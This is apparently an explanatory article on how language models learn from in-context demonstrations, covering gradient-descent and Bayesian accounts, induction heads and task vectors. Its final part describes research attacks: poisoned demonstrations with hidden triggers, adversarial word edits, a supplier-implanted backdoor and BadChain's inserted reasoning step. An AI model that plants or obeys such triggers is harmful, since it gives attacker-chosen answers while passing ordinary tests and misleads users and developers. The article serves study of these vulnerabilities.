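An attention head combines information from earlier tokens in a similar way. Each earlier token has a *key* $k_i$ and a *value* $v_i$, and the current token has a vector $q$ to compare with the keys. In *linear attention*, a simplified version, the head's output is

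$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \, (k_i \cdot q)$$

If $k_i = x_i$, $q = x$ and $v_i = \frac{\eta}{N} y_i$, the two sums are identical. The head compares the query with each demonstrated input and adds up the demonstrated answers in proportion to the match, without storing coefficients.

For example, let the hidden rule be $y = 2x$, with demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. With a step size of 0.4, the prediction is $\frac{0.4}{2}(2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$, which is correct. With a step size of 0.2, it would be 3. A single step is exact here only because the rule has one coefficient and the step size suits these inputs. Problems with many coefficients usually need more steps, which a network can take with more layers.

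### What the trained networks turned out to do

The derivation shows that attention can take a gradient step, but not that it learns to do so in training. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems and compared it with their construction. The predictions were almost the same, and after a simple rescaling the trained weights matched the constructed ones. The trained layer and the construction also failed in the same way on inputs much larger than those in training. This is stronger evidence that they use the same method than their shared success is, because any good method would get the easy cases right.

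Deeper models, with two or five layers, outperformed the same number of plain gradient descent steps. The researchers matched them with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps to speed up progress. For the five-layer model, this required tuning ten extra parameters, which may explain some of the close match.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that full transformers can also take a gradient step and do *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. But when they trained a 16-layer transformer on problems with eight coefficients, its predictions closely matched those of exact least squares and were much further from those of a single gradient step. Which method fitted best depended on the network's depth and the amount of noise in the data. The claim that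 transformers learn by gradient descent is therefore accurate for the one-layer case. A deep network gets close to the exact solution, but these comparisons don't show how.

### The prompt as a change of weights

Gradient descent changes weights, whereas in-context learning leaves them alone. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, connect the two with an identity that holds for any prompt. In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a small network that processes every token separately. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of that small network, $A(x)$ the attention output for the query alone, and $A(C, x)$ the output when the context $C$ comes before it. Now define

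$$\Delta W = \frac{W \big(A(C, x) - A(x)\big) \, A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W A(C, x)$, because $A(x)^T A(x)$ cancels the denominator. So the network with changed weights and no context computes the same thing as the original network with the context. $\Delta W$ is a *rank-1* matrix, meaning it is built from just two vectors. This version of the formula leaves out skip connections, which let information bypass a layer. Including them also requires changing a bias vector. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer transformer, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

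The identity is exact, but it explains less than it seems to, because it also holds for a prompt without demonstrations and for a network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues add the context one token at a time and write the resulting changes as gradient steps, but they acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written that way. Whether the changes amount to learning therefore has to be tested experimentally. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit changes reduced the error much as real fine-tuning on the same demonstrations did, and pointed in similar directions.

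Unlike a fine-tuning update, $\Delta W$ changes with each query, so in general no single new set of weights reproduces the prompt's effect exactly. Dherin and colleagues could approximate one by averaging over many queries, but they tested this only on a one-layer model. The comparison of harmful demonstrations with a temporary fine-tuning run, which comes up again with many-shot jailbreaking, is therefore inexact.

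### Objections to the gradient-descent account

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the evidence comes from models unlike real language models. The hand-constructed weights have properties that the weights of real language models lack. The trained models were trained specifically for in-context learning, using only prompts full of demonstrations, whereas GPT-3 acquired the ability by training on ordinary text. Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a pretrained language model. The two behaved inconsistently as the dataset and the number of demonstrations varied, and they changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The researchers concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

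The mathematics also simplifies how real transformers work. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out that practical transformers use *softmax* attention, which turns the comparisons into positive shares that add up to 1, while the derivation above needs linear attention. The derivation also assumes a regression task in which each token contains both an input and its answer, but tokens in ordinary text don't have that structure.

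The second objection has partial answers. Von Oswald and colleagues still found a match with softmax attention, though a weaker one. When they put inputs and answers in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to copy each answer next to its input in the first layer and take the gradient step in the second. The copying resembles what *induction heads* do in language models. Real tasks are rarely linear, but earlier layers could convert the inputs into a form in which a linear rule works. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) gives constructions for this and reports finding some of the predicted mechanisms in trained transformers.

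None of these replies addresses LLaMa-7B. Dherin and colleagues' identity covers softmax attention, but it would hold whatever the model was doing, so it can't show whether the model is performing gradient descent. The evidence for gradient descent is strong for small networks whose weights researchers have examined, but weak for pretrained language models.

### Where the accounts disagree

On linear regression, the two accounts are hard to separate because they describe different things. The Bayesian account specifies which answer is best, and gradient descent is one procedure for finding it. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* that if the coefficients come from a normal distribution and the answers contain some noise, the average of the Bayesian posterior is exactly the ridge regression estimate, with the penalty set by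 the noise. A network that converges on ridge regression is therefore consistent with both accounts.

The two explanations do differ on wrong demonstrations. In the gradient step, a wrong answer shifts the prediction in proportion to the size of the error and to how well its input matches the query. In the example with $y = 2x$, lowering the second answer by 4 moves the prediction from 6 to 1.2, while lowering the first by 4 moves it only to 3.6. A Bayesian choosing between a few fixed rules would mostly ignore one odd demonstration. With the fourfold evidence from the earlier example, seven demonstrations against one leave odds of $4^6$, or 4,096 to 1, for the majority rule. Jiao and colleagues' models often followed the single wrong demonstration, so they were clearly not doing that. They don't fit the gradient step well either, because the position of the wrong demonstration affected their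 answers, while the gradient step's sum is the same in any order.

The two explanations also disagree about new tasks. If the training problems are regressions that use only a limited set of coefficients, an ideal Bayesian would learn that no others exist and always pick from that set, while a gradient step would fit any coefficients. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which transformers trained on few tasks memorised them. With enough tasks, they instead learned a general method that also works on new ones, even though memorising would still have given the best score on the training distribution. With an intermediate number, they first learned the general method and later switched to memorising.

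This may explain why GINC and the linear functions gave opposite results, since GINC had five concepts and Garg and colleagues' smallest training set had 10,000 functions. It is also a problem for the strict Bayesian account, because the model behaves as if its prior were broader than the one it was trained on.

Aswadi and colleagues wanted to measure that prior directly, because the earlier experiments had only compared predictions, and different priors can lead to the same prediction. Suppose one demonstration shows that two unknown coefficients add up to 1. One model might assign most of the probability to both being about 0.5, while another assigns equal probability to 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Each coefficient averages 0.5 in both models, so their average predictions are the same for every query.

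Their method samples many continuations of a prompt from the model and infers the task each one implies. The distribution of those tasks is the model's posterior, or its prior if the prompt is empty. The first test used a transformer trained on sequences of zeros and ones, each with its own fixed share of ones. After a prompt with 5 ones in 32 tokens, the recovered posterior closely matched the correct one, which is centred near 18%. The recovered distributions also showed the switch from memorising to a general method and the later return to memorising, so these changes weren't artefacts of comparing predictions.

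### Back to pretrained models

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, applied the Bayesian comparison to ordinary language models. They drew random functions from *Gaussian processes*, which are probability distributions over curves, some smooth and some jagged. The best possible prediction for these functions is known exactly. They gave Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights up to 49 demonstrations as text and asked for the function's value at a new point.

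The models' errors generally approached the lowest possible as demonstrations accumulated, and were well below those of a method that copies the answer of the nearest demonstration. The two larger models performed about equally well, and better than the smallest. These models had learned from text, with no special training on such prompts, so the result answers part of Shen and colleagues' complaint. But it doesn't show how the network arrives at its predictions.

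The researchers also tested what kind of function the models' answers favour, by checking which Gaussian process made those answers most likely. Processes that produce jagged functions fit best, even when the true function was smooth. This was partly due to the measure, because jagged processes allow a wider range of answers. After correcting for this, smoother processes fit better in some cases. Fine-tuning on smooth functions shifted the models' answers towards smoother functions, so further training can change how a model responds to the same demonstrations.

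Tang and colleagues instead studied the internal activity of a pretrained model, Llama-3-8B. They reasoned that if tasks differ in only a few respects, a model that infers the task should hold the result in a small part of that activity. They gave the model demonstrations of factual relations, then corrupted the prompts so that the demonstrations no longer shared one relation, which lowered its accuracy. They then copied part of the model's activity from the intact prompt into its run on the corrupted one. Copying about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the others restored none. When they copied those few dimensions from a prompt about a different relation, the model's answers shifted towards that relation. The result of the inference is therefore compact enough to move from one prompt to another, though the experiment doesn't show how the model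 inferred the task.

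## Attention heads that carry the task in large models

Researchers looking for the parts of a network that infer the task from the demonstrations have focused on attention heads, because transformers use them to move information between tokens. An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones, then adds information from them to the current token's vector, weighted by how well each one matches. GPT-J, which is used in several of the experiments below, has 448 heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers.

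### Induction heads

An *induction head* continues a sequence the way it went last time. Take the text "Ada Lopez rang. Ada", counting each word as one token:

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* copies information from each token into the next one. The vector for "Lopez" now records that "Ada" came just before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the second "Ada" with these records and finds the match at "Lopez".
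3. The head copies "Lopez" into the current token's vector, which raises the probability of "Lopez" as the next token.

This takes at least two layers, because the vector for "Lopez" initially contains nothing that connects it with "Ada". The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers detect induction heads by feeding the model a random sequence twice in a row and measuring how strongly each head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence.

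Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might do most of the in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than by few-shot accuracy, since a model that uses its context well should improve as the text goes on.

In nearly all of their 34 transformers, this measure jumped early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The advantage of late tokens over early ones rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in negative log-likelihood, which means the model gave late tokens roughly 1.5 times the probability of early ones on average. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither the jump nor induction heads. The same change made one model worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry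 Potter*, where the two earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

The timing is only a correlation, because something else might change at the same point in training. The researchers also ran two experiments in which they intervened on the attention heads. In one, they altered the heads so that each token carried some information about its predecessor from the start. One-layer models then also showed the jump, and deeper models showed it sooner. In the other, they *ablated* heads (removed them from the trained model) and measured the damage. Induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning in small models made only of attention layers. The researchers considered the ablations only suggestive for small models that also had the usual processing networks between attention layers.

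"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations on its full-scale models, so its evidence for those models comes from timing and examples. In a model with 13 billion weights, some heads that copied random sequences also matched more abstract patterns. One matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on lines that followed one of four templates, each labelled with a number. At "January bird", it attended mainly to the label of "April fish", which follows the same template, rather than that of "grey bird", which shares a word. About 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

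Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, later ablated heads in pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They tested the models on random tokens arranged in nested repeating patterns, where the correct token to follow another depended on what had come before it. Without their induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Some of the induction heads had learned from the prompt which earlier occurrence to copy from. This is good causal evidence, but it only covers repeated sequences, and induction heads are by definition heads that continue such sequences.

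Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out how an induction head forms. They trained a two-layer transformer on lists of labelled items. Each list ended with one of the items repeated, and the model had to supply its label. They proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. Only three of these mattered. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the repeated item attend to the label of its earlier copy, and one outputs that label. When they let only these three change, the head formed just as well and slightly faster.

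They also proved that the three always develop in the same order, and that the time this takes grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. The proofs assume a simplified network whose weights all start at zero, and a simplified task in which the queried item always appears earlier in the prompt. Literal copying can solve that task, but it can't give the opposite of "happy" when the demonstrations contain only the opposites of other words.

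### Extracting the task as a vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model compresses the demonstrations into one vector that stands for the task, then applies it to the query. One of their prompts is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the answer is "Yellow". They tested the idea as follows:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations with a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and save the vector at the last arrow after some middle layer. This is the *task vector*. Because of the dummy query, it can't contain the answer for corn.
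2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, without demonstrations.
3. At the same layer, replace the arrow's vector with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, inserting the vector kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting. Without it, the models reached only 10–20%. The best layer to use was similar in all the LLaMA models, whatever their size.

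The vector could also override demonstrations that were still in the prompt. When the demonstrations gave the last item of a list and the researchers inserted the vector for the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. With past-tense demonstrations and the vector for "-ing" forms, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the researchers converted the vectors into words, some of the words named the task, such as "English" for translation from French, although the prompt had never mentioned English.

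### The heads behind the vector

Hendel and colleagues took the whole vector at one position and left open which parts of the network had produced it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced it to particular heads. For each task $t$, they recorded the average output $\bar{a}^t$ of every head at the last token of prompts with ten demonstrations. Then they shuffled the labels to get a corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$, replaced the output of one head $a$ with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

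$$\text{effect}(a) = p(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a := \bar{a}^t) - p(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.15. The researchers averaged the effect over many tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads, only 10 of the 448 in GPT-J. The *function vector* for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

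$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \text{top heads}} \bar{a}^t$$

They added this vector to the last token about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels + vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
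| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures cover only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. Results also varied widely between tasks. With no demonstrations, GPT-J's vector worked on 83.2% of capital-city queries but only 19.7% of past-tense queries.

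The vectors worked in ordinary sentences too. After 'The word "x" means', GPT-J hardly ever continued with an antonym, but with the antonym vector it did so 55.2% of the time. Adding a vector in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer. Todd and colleagues could sometimes also combine tasks by adding and subtracting their vectors. They took the vector for "copy the last item of a list", added the one for "give the capital of the first item", and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector made GPT-J give the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten demonstrations of that task. The same method worked only 7% of the time for antonyms.

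### Limits of a single vector

Both teams used simple tasks, and Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with single-token answers. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, give a reason to expect task vectors to have trouble with harder tasks. They conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration, blended from all the original ones. If the model uses demonstrations the way a gradient step does, one blended demonstration $(x', y')$ can only produce predictions that are multiples of $y'$. Suppose the task is to swap two coordinates, turning (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, 0). The two answers are not multiples of the same $y'$, so one blended demonstration fails, although two separate ones would be enough.

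The researchers derived the blending for transformers with linear attention, so it's uncertain whether the result applies to real models. But they also constructed one-to-one mappings that a single blended demonstration can't represent in this way, and task vectors failed on these mappings in real language models too. Inserting several vectors into a few-shot prompt consistently outperformed the standard method.

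*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that both kinds of vector tend to work only when taken from the colon just before an answer, so the model doesn't seem to keep the task in this form while it reads the rest of the prompt. In the same experiments, function vectors did not get Gemma 3 models to do tasks zero-shot.

Different methods can select different heads for the same tasks. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their output on task prompts differs from their usual output. For one group of tasks, only two of its ten heads were among the ten that Todd and colleagues' method selected. Several sets of heads may carry enough information about a task to make a usable vector.

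### Which heads matter for few-shot accuracy

Researchers had proposed both induction heads and the heads behind function vectors as the mechanism of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head both as an induction head and as a function-vector head, then took the top 2% on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5–15% in the others. But the scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile as an induction head, and vice versa.

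The correlation matters because removing induction heads may also remove some function-vector ability. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top heads of each kind, few-shot accuracy fell in both cases, but more for function-vector heads. They then repeated the test, sparing any head in the top 2% of the other group. In models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

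This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, but Yin and Steinhardt also ran the older test, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens. On that test, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, though the difference shrank with size. Induction heads appear to help a model predict running text that repeats itself, while function-vector heads appear to help it do a demonstrated task. The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them by their effect on few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by selecting the heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others.

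Models may still need induction heads to develop function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, whose developers published versions from throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then declined, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is an easy first step towards the more abstract mechanism, but they haven't tested what happens if induction heads never form.

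### False demonstrations

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied what happens inside a model when the demonstrations have wrong labels. In their main setting, the wrong labels were consistent within each prompt, so that every sports story might be labeled "business". They used 14 classification datasets and up to 40 demonstrations. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with false labels than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the specific wrong label that matched the demonstrations, so it was following them.

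Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to read a prediction after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with false and correct demonstrations. The two then diverged sharply at what they call the *critical layers*. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with false ones. They call this fall *overthinking*, because the model would have done better to stop early. They found it in models of different sizes and in instruction-tuned ones.

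They then removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16:

| Parts removed | Accuracy with false labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| All late layers | 47.7 | 64.0 |
| Late attention heads only | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| Late processing networks only | 38.0 | 65.8 |

Late attention heads therefore account for nearly all of the accuracy loss that removing the late layers can reverse. But even at its best, accuracy with false labels was some 16 points below accuracy with correct labels, so for many inputs the model did not have the right answer before the late layers. The effect was strongest in GPT-J. Removing the late layers raised accuracy by under three points in GPT-2 XL and about one point in GPT-NeoX.

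To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues used a toy task with the labels "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal". In one prompt, vegetables such as "tomato" and "garlic" were all mislabelled "sport". When the query was "beet", some heads attended to those labels and made "sport" a more likely answer. The researchers call these *false induction heads*. Setting the output of the five heads in GPT-J that did this most to zero reduced the gap between correct and false demonstrations by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, with only a small loss when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped.

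About three fifths of the gap remains. Other heads may contribute, or, as the researchers suggest, setting a head's output to zero may itself disturb the network. The benefit was also less reliable when only half the labels were false. In that case, the gap shrank by 15.1% on average but widened on two datasets.

### A shared mechanism

False induction heads attend to the labels of similar demonstrations and promote them whether or not they are correct, so correct labels lead to the right answer. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found a related process in a harmless addition task where every demonstrated sum is off by one. The model computes the ordinary sum, then applies the shift it learned from the demonstrations. The paper compares this to false labels, where the model likewise seems to reach the ordinary answer first and change it later. It also identifies two other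 groups of heads involved, so five heads are unlikely to be the whole circuit.

Hendel and colleagues' experiment with conflicting tasks also fits this, since the same later layers mostly carried out the task in the inserted vector even when the demonstrations in the prompt showed a different task.

The mechanism may still have separable parts, with one set of heads identifying the task and another copying the labels. The function-vector heads in GPT-J are mostly in the early-to-middle layers, and the false induction heads come later, which resembles the early and late groups Jiao and colleagues found with one wrong demonstration. If this division holds, a developer might be able to weaken the copying alone.

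Halawi and colleagues found that removing five heads from GPT-J hardly affected its accuracy with correct labels, which is encouraging. But they measured this on tasks such as sentiment and topic classification, which a model can partly do from pretraining. They didn't test whether GPT-J can still learn a task without those heads when a user gives a label a new meaning or invents a category, which depends on the model copying labels from the demonstrations.

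## Poisoned demonstrations in classification and reasoning prompts

A handful of demonstrations fits many different rules, and the model can't tell a regularity that the prompt's author intended from one that an adversary planted. An attack can therefore succeed without a single wrong label. Take four labelled film reviews and a feature T, which can be any property of the text that has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion:

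| Demonstration | Opinion | T | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favourable | Absent | Positive |
| 2 | Unfavourable | Present | Negative |
| 3 | Favourable | Absent | Positive |
| 4 | Unfavourable | Present | Negative |

Even if only opinion and T can matter, four rules agree with every line, because two of the four possible combinations never occur. The rules differ only on those two:

| Query | Opinion alone | T alone | Negative if either | Negative only if both |
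|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, T absent | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Unfavourable, T present | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Favourable, T present | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Unfavourable, T absent | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |

An attacker wants the model to follow the rule "Negative if either". A model that did so would label every ordinary review correctly and every review containing T negative, so clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) would both be 100%. Removing T from demonstration 4 helps the attacker by ruling out "T alone" and "Negative only if both", which leaves only the intended rule and the planted one. The attacker then leaves out any favourable review that contains T and is labelled "Positive", because a single one would rule out the planted rule.

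Real text has far more than two features. With $d$ yes-or-no features there are $2^d$ combinations, and $n$ demonstrations give the answer for at most $n$ of them, so at least $2^{2^d - n}$ rules still fit the demonstrations. Four demonstrations leave at least 16 rules if there are three features, and at least $2^{1020}$ if there are ten. Which of these rules the model follows must therefore depend mostly on its existing preferences.

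### Which rule models prefer

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which feature GPT-3 relies on when two features predict the labels equally well. They prompted two versions of the model with 16 such demonstrations. In one prompt, every text labelled "1" was a favourable film review and every text labelled "0" was an unfavourable restaurant review. The queries then combined the features differently, for example in favourable restaurant reviews.

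The original GPT-3 and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 both mostly relied on sentiment rather than topic, length or final punctuation, so an adversary can't assume that any planted feature will determine the model's answer. But the preference depended on the task and the model. On one task about whether a sentence follows from another, GPT-3 relied on the genre of the text for 87.9% of the queries, while text-davinci-002 did so for only 28.7%. Neither model had a clear preference on toxic comments.

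Unambiguous demonstrations had a surprisingly weak effect. The researchers replaced half the demonstrations with ones that fitted only the feature they wanted the model to use. When this was the less usual feature, text-davinci-002 followed it on about 52% of queries on average, up from 30.5%. Even with eight demonstrations that contradicted its preferred rule, the model still followed that rule about half the time.

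### Correct labels and a planted feature

In those prompts, either feature could explain every label. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) describe an attack called ICLAttack, which instead plants a feature that leaves the ordinary task intact, like T in the second version of the example. The attacker writes the demonstrations for a deployed system, such as a spam filter, but doesn't change the model's weights. The system's users can only submit queries.

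One version of the attack adds a fixed sentence to some of the demonstrations that carry the target label, and works on queries that contain the same sentence. The other leaves the texts alone and alters the wording that links text to label in some demonstrations. It works when the system presents a query in the altered wording, so the user's text doesn't change. Both versions keep every label correct, so checking the labels against the texts would reveal no errors.

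The researchers tested film reviews (SST-2), offensive posts (OLID) and news topics (AG's News), with around 10 or 12 demonstrations, of which they altered four to six. The models had between 1.3 and 180 billion weights. The average ASR on the OPT models was 95.0%. These are some of the results for film reviews:

| Model | Clean accuracy, no attack | Altered texts: clean accuracy | Altered texts: ASR | Altered wording: clean accuracy | Altered wording: ASR |
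|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 88.85 | 88.03 | 98.68 | 87.48 | 94.61 |
| OPT-13B | 92.04 | 93.52 | 93.18 | 90.17 | 100 |
| OPT-66B | 92.86 | 93.36 | 98.24 | 94.34 | 81.85 |
| Falcon-180B | 92.97 | 94.51 | 86.58 | 95.06 | 80.76 |

When the wording was altered, OPT-13B gave the attacker's label on every attacked query. Its clean accuracy fell by less than two points, which a developer testing the system on ordinary reviews would hardly notice. The largest model was somewhat less vulnerable, but the attack still worked at least 80% of the time. The planted sentence has no such effect by itself. When Zhao, Jia and colleagues put it in the queries but left the demonstrations unaltered, the attack success rate on the three smallest OPT models was between 1% and 3%.

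The fit between rule and demonstrations doesn't fully explain the attack's success, because prompts that were equally good evidence for a rule gave very different results depending on where the planted sentence appeared. On OPT-6.7B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.78% with the sentence at the end of each altered text and of the query, 36.19% with it at the start of both, and 19.80% with it at random positions.

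Literal copying could explain the difference. A sentence at the end of a review comes just before the label, so an induction head that matches the planted sentence would copy the attacker's label, much as the false induction heads in GPT-J copied wrong labels. This explanation is untested here, since the researchers didn't remove any heads. It is also incomplete, because a version that used a type of sentence structure as the trigger, with no repeated words to copy, still reached an average ASR of 71.73%.

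They also attacked GPT-4 on summarising Chinese texts, with an attack success rate of 92.67%. In that test they changed the answers in the demonstrations and added a biased instruction, so the result is weak evidence on whether correctly labelled demonstrations would fool GPT-4.

### Attacks without a trigger

Both versions of ICLAttack need a trigger in the query or its wording. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes advICL, an attack that makes small edits to words in the demonstrated texts but leaves the labels and the query unchanged. It has no target label, so any wrong answer counts as a success.

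The attack searches for small edits to the demonstrations that make the model answer incorrectly. It ranks the words in the demonstrations by importance, tries several edits on each, and keeps the edit that most lowers the probability of the correct answer, provided the text stays close to its original meaning. It stops once the answer is wrong or it runs out of attempts. The attacker needs the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights.

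In this experiment, ASR is the share of queries that the model answers correctly with clean demonstrations but gets wrong after the edits. It rose with the number of demonstrations on all four tasks and for all three models tested. For LLaMA-7B on DBPedia, which has 14 topic labels, ASR was 59.39% with one demonstration, 91.33% with four and 97.72% with eight. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that extra demonstrations make in-context learning less robust.

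Their numbers for film reviews suggest a milder reading:

| LLaMA-7B, film reviews | 1 demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with clean demonstrations | 69.0 | 81.8 | 92.2 |
| Accuracy under attack | 40.0 | 45.8 | 40.2 |
| ASR | 41.90 | 44.01 | 56.42 |

The attack success rate rose mainly because adding demonstrations raised the model's accuracy without the attack. Its accuracy under attack was the same with eight demonstrations as with one. On DBPedia, however, accuracy under attack fell from 28.8% to 1.8%. But the attacker could edit every demonstration, so adding demonstrations also gave the attacker more text to edit. The experiment doesn't test what happens when an adversary controls one demonstration and the developer adds clean ones.

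The basic attack also requires knowing the query, because the search optimises the edits for it. The same demonstrations did much less damage with other queries, and in a few cases slightly improved accuracy. The researchers therefore ran a second search over 15 queries at once. With eight demonstrations, the edits it found lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy on unseen queries by 72.32% of its original value on DBPedia, 40.95% on film reviews and 9.66% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the last task, the damage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew.

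### A backdoor in the weights

An earlier attack altered the model and left the prompt to the user. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the attacker is a company that supplies the model. It fine-tunes the model to give a chosen label whenever a trigger appears in one task, however the user phrases the prompt, and to behave normally otherwise.

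To implant the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. They then tested the models with four clean demonstrations in formats not used in fine-tuning. On film reviews, the attack success rate was 48% for a model with 1.3 billion weights, 99% for one with 2.7 billion and 100% for GPT-J, which has 6 billion. The rates were lower on DBPedia, at 2%, 9% and 81%. The backdoor also damaged other abilities. GPT-J's score for translating German into English fell from about 28.5 BLEU to 11.8 after the film-review backdoor was added.

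Users who try several prompts and keep the most accurate one may make an attack more likely to succeed. Across 12 formats for the film-review task, the more accurate formats tended to have a higher attack success rate (ASR). A prompt that helps the model recognise the task also seems to trigger the behaviour the attacker attached to it.

Zhao, Jia and colleagues compared their results with these and found that poisoning the demonstrations worked about as well on film reviews without any fine-tuning, and far better on the smallest model (96.81% against 48%). The comparison favours ICLAttack because its attacker writes the demonstrations, while the model supplier's backdoor has to work on prompts that weren't used in the fine-tuning. A user can inspect or replace suspect demonstrations, but needs access to the model's weights to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning.

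### An extra step in the reasoning

Planting a trigger and changing answers is not enough to make an attack reliable on problems that take several steps. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested an existing attack that adds a trigger to some of the demonstrated questions and changes their answers. Its attack success rate never exceeded 18.3% on six reasoning tasks, even when the demonstrations included chains of thought, and poisoning more demonstrations didn't help. The chains of thought still led to the original answers, so they didn't support the altered ones.

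BadChain poisons some of the demonstrations in a prompt by adding a reasoning step that changes the correct result to the attacker's. Each poisoned demonstration contains a question with the trigger, the correct reasoning, the added step, and the altered answer, in that order. In the arithmetic tasks, the added step multiplied the result by 2.1. For multiple-choice questions it moved the answer one letter down the alphabet, and for yes-or-no questions it reversed the answer. The attacker also puts the trigger into the query. Xiang and colleagues imagine the attacker as a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts the prompt on its way to the model.

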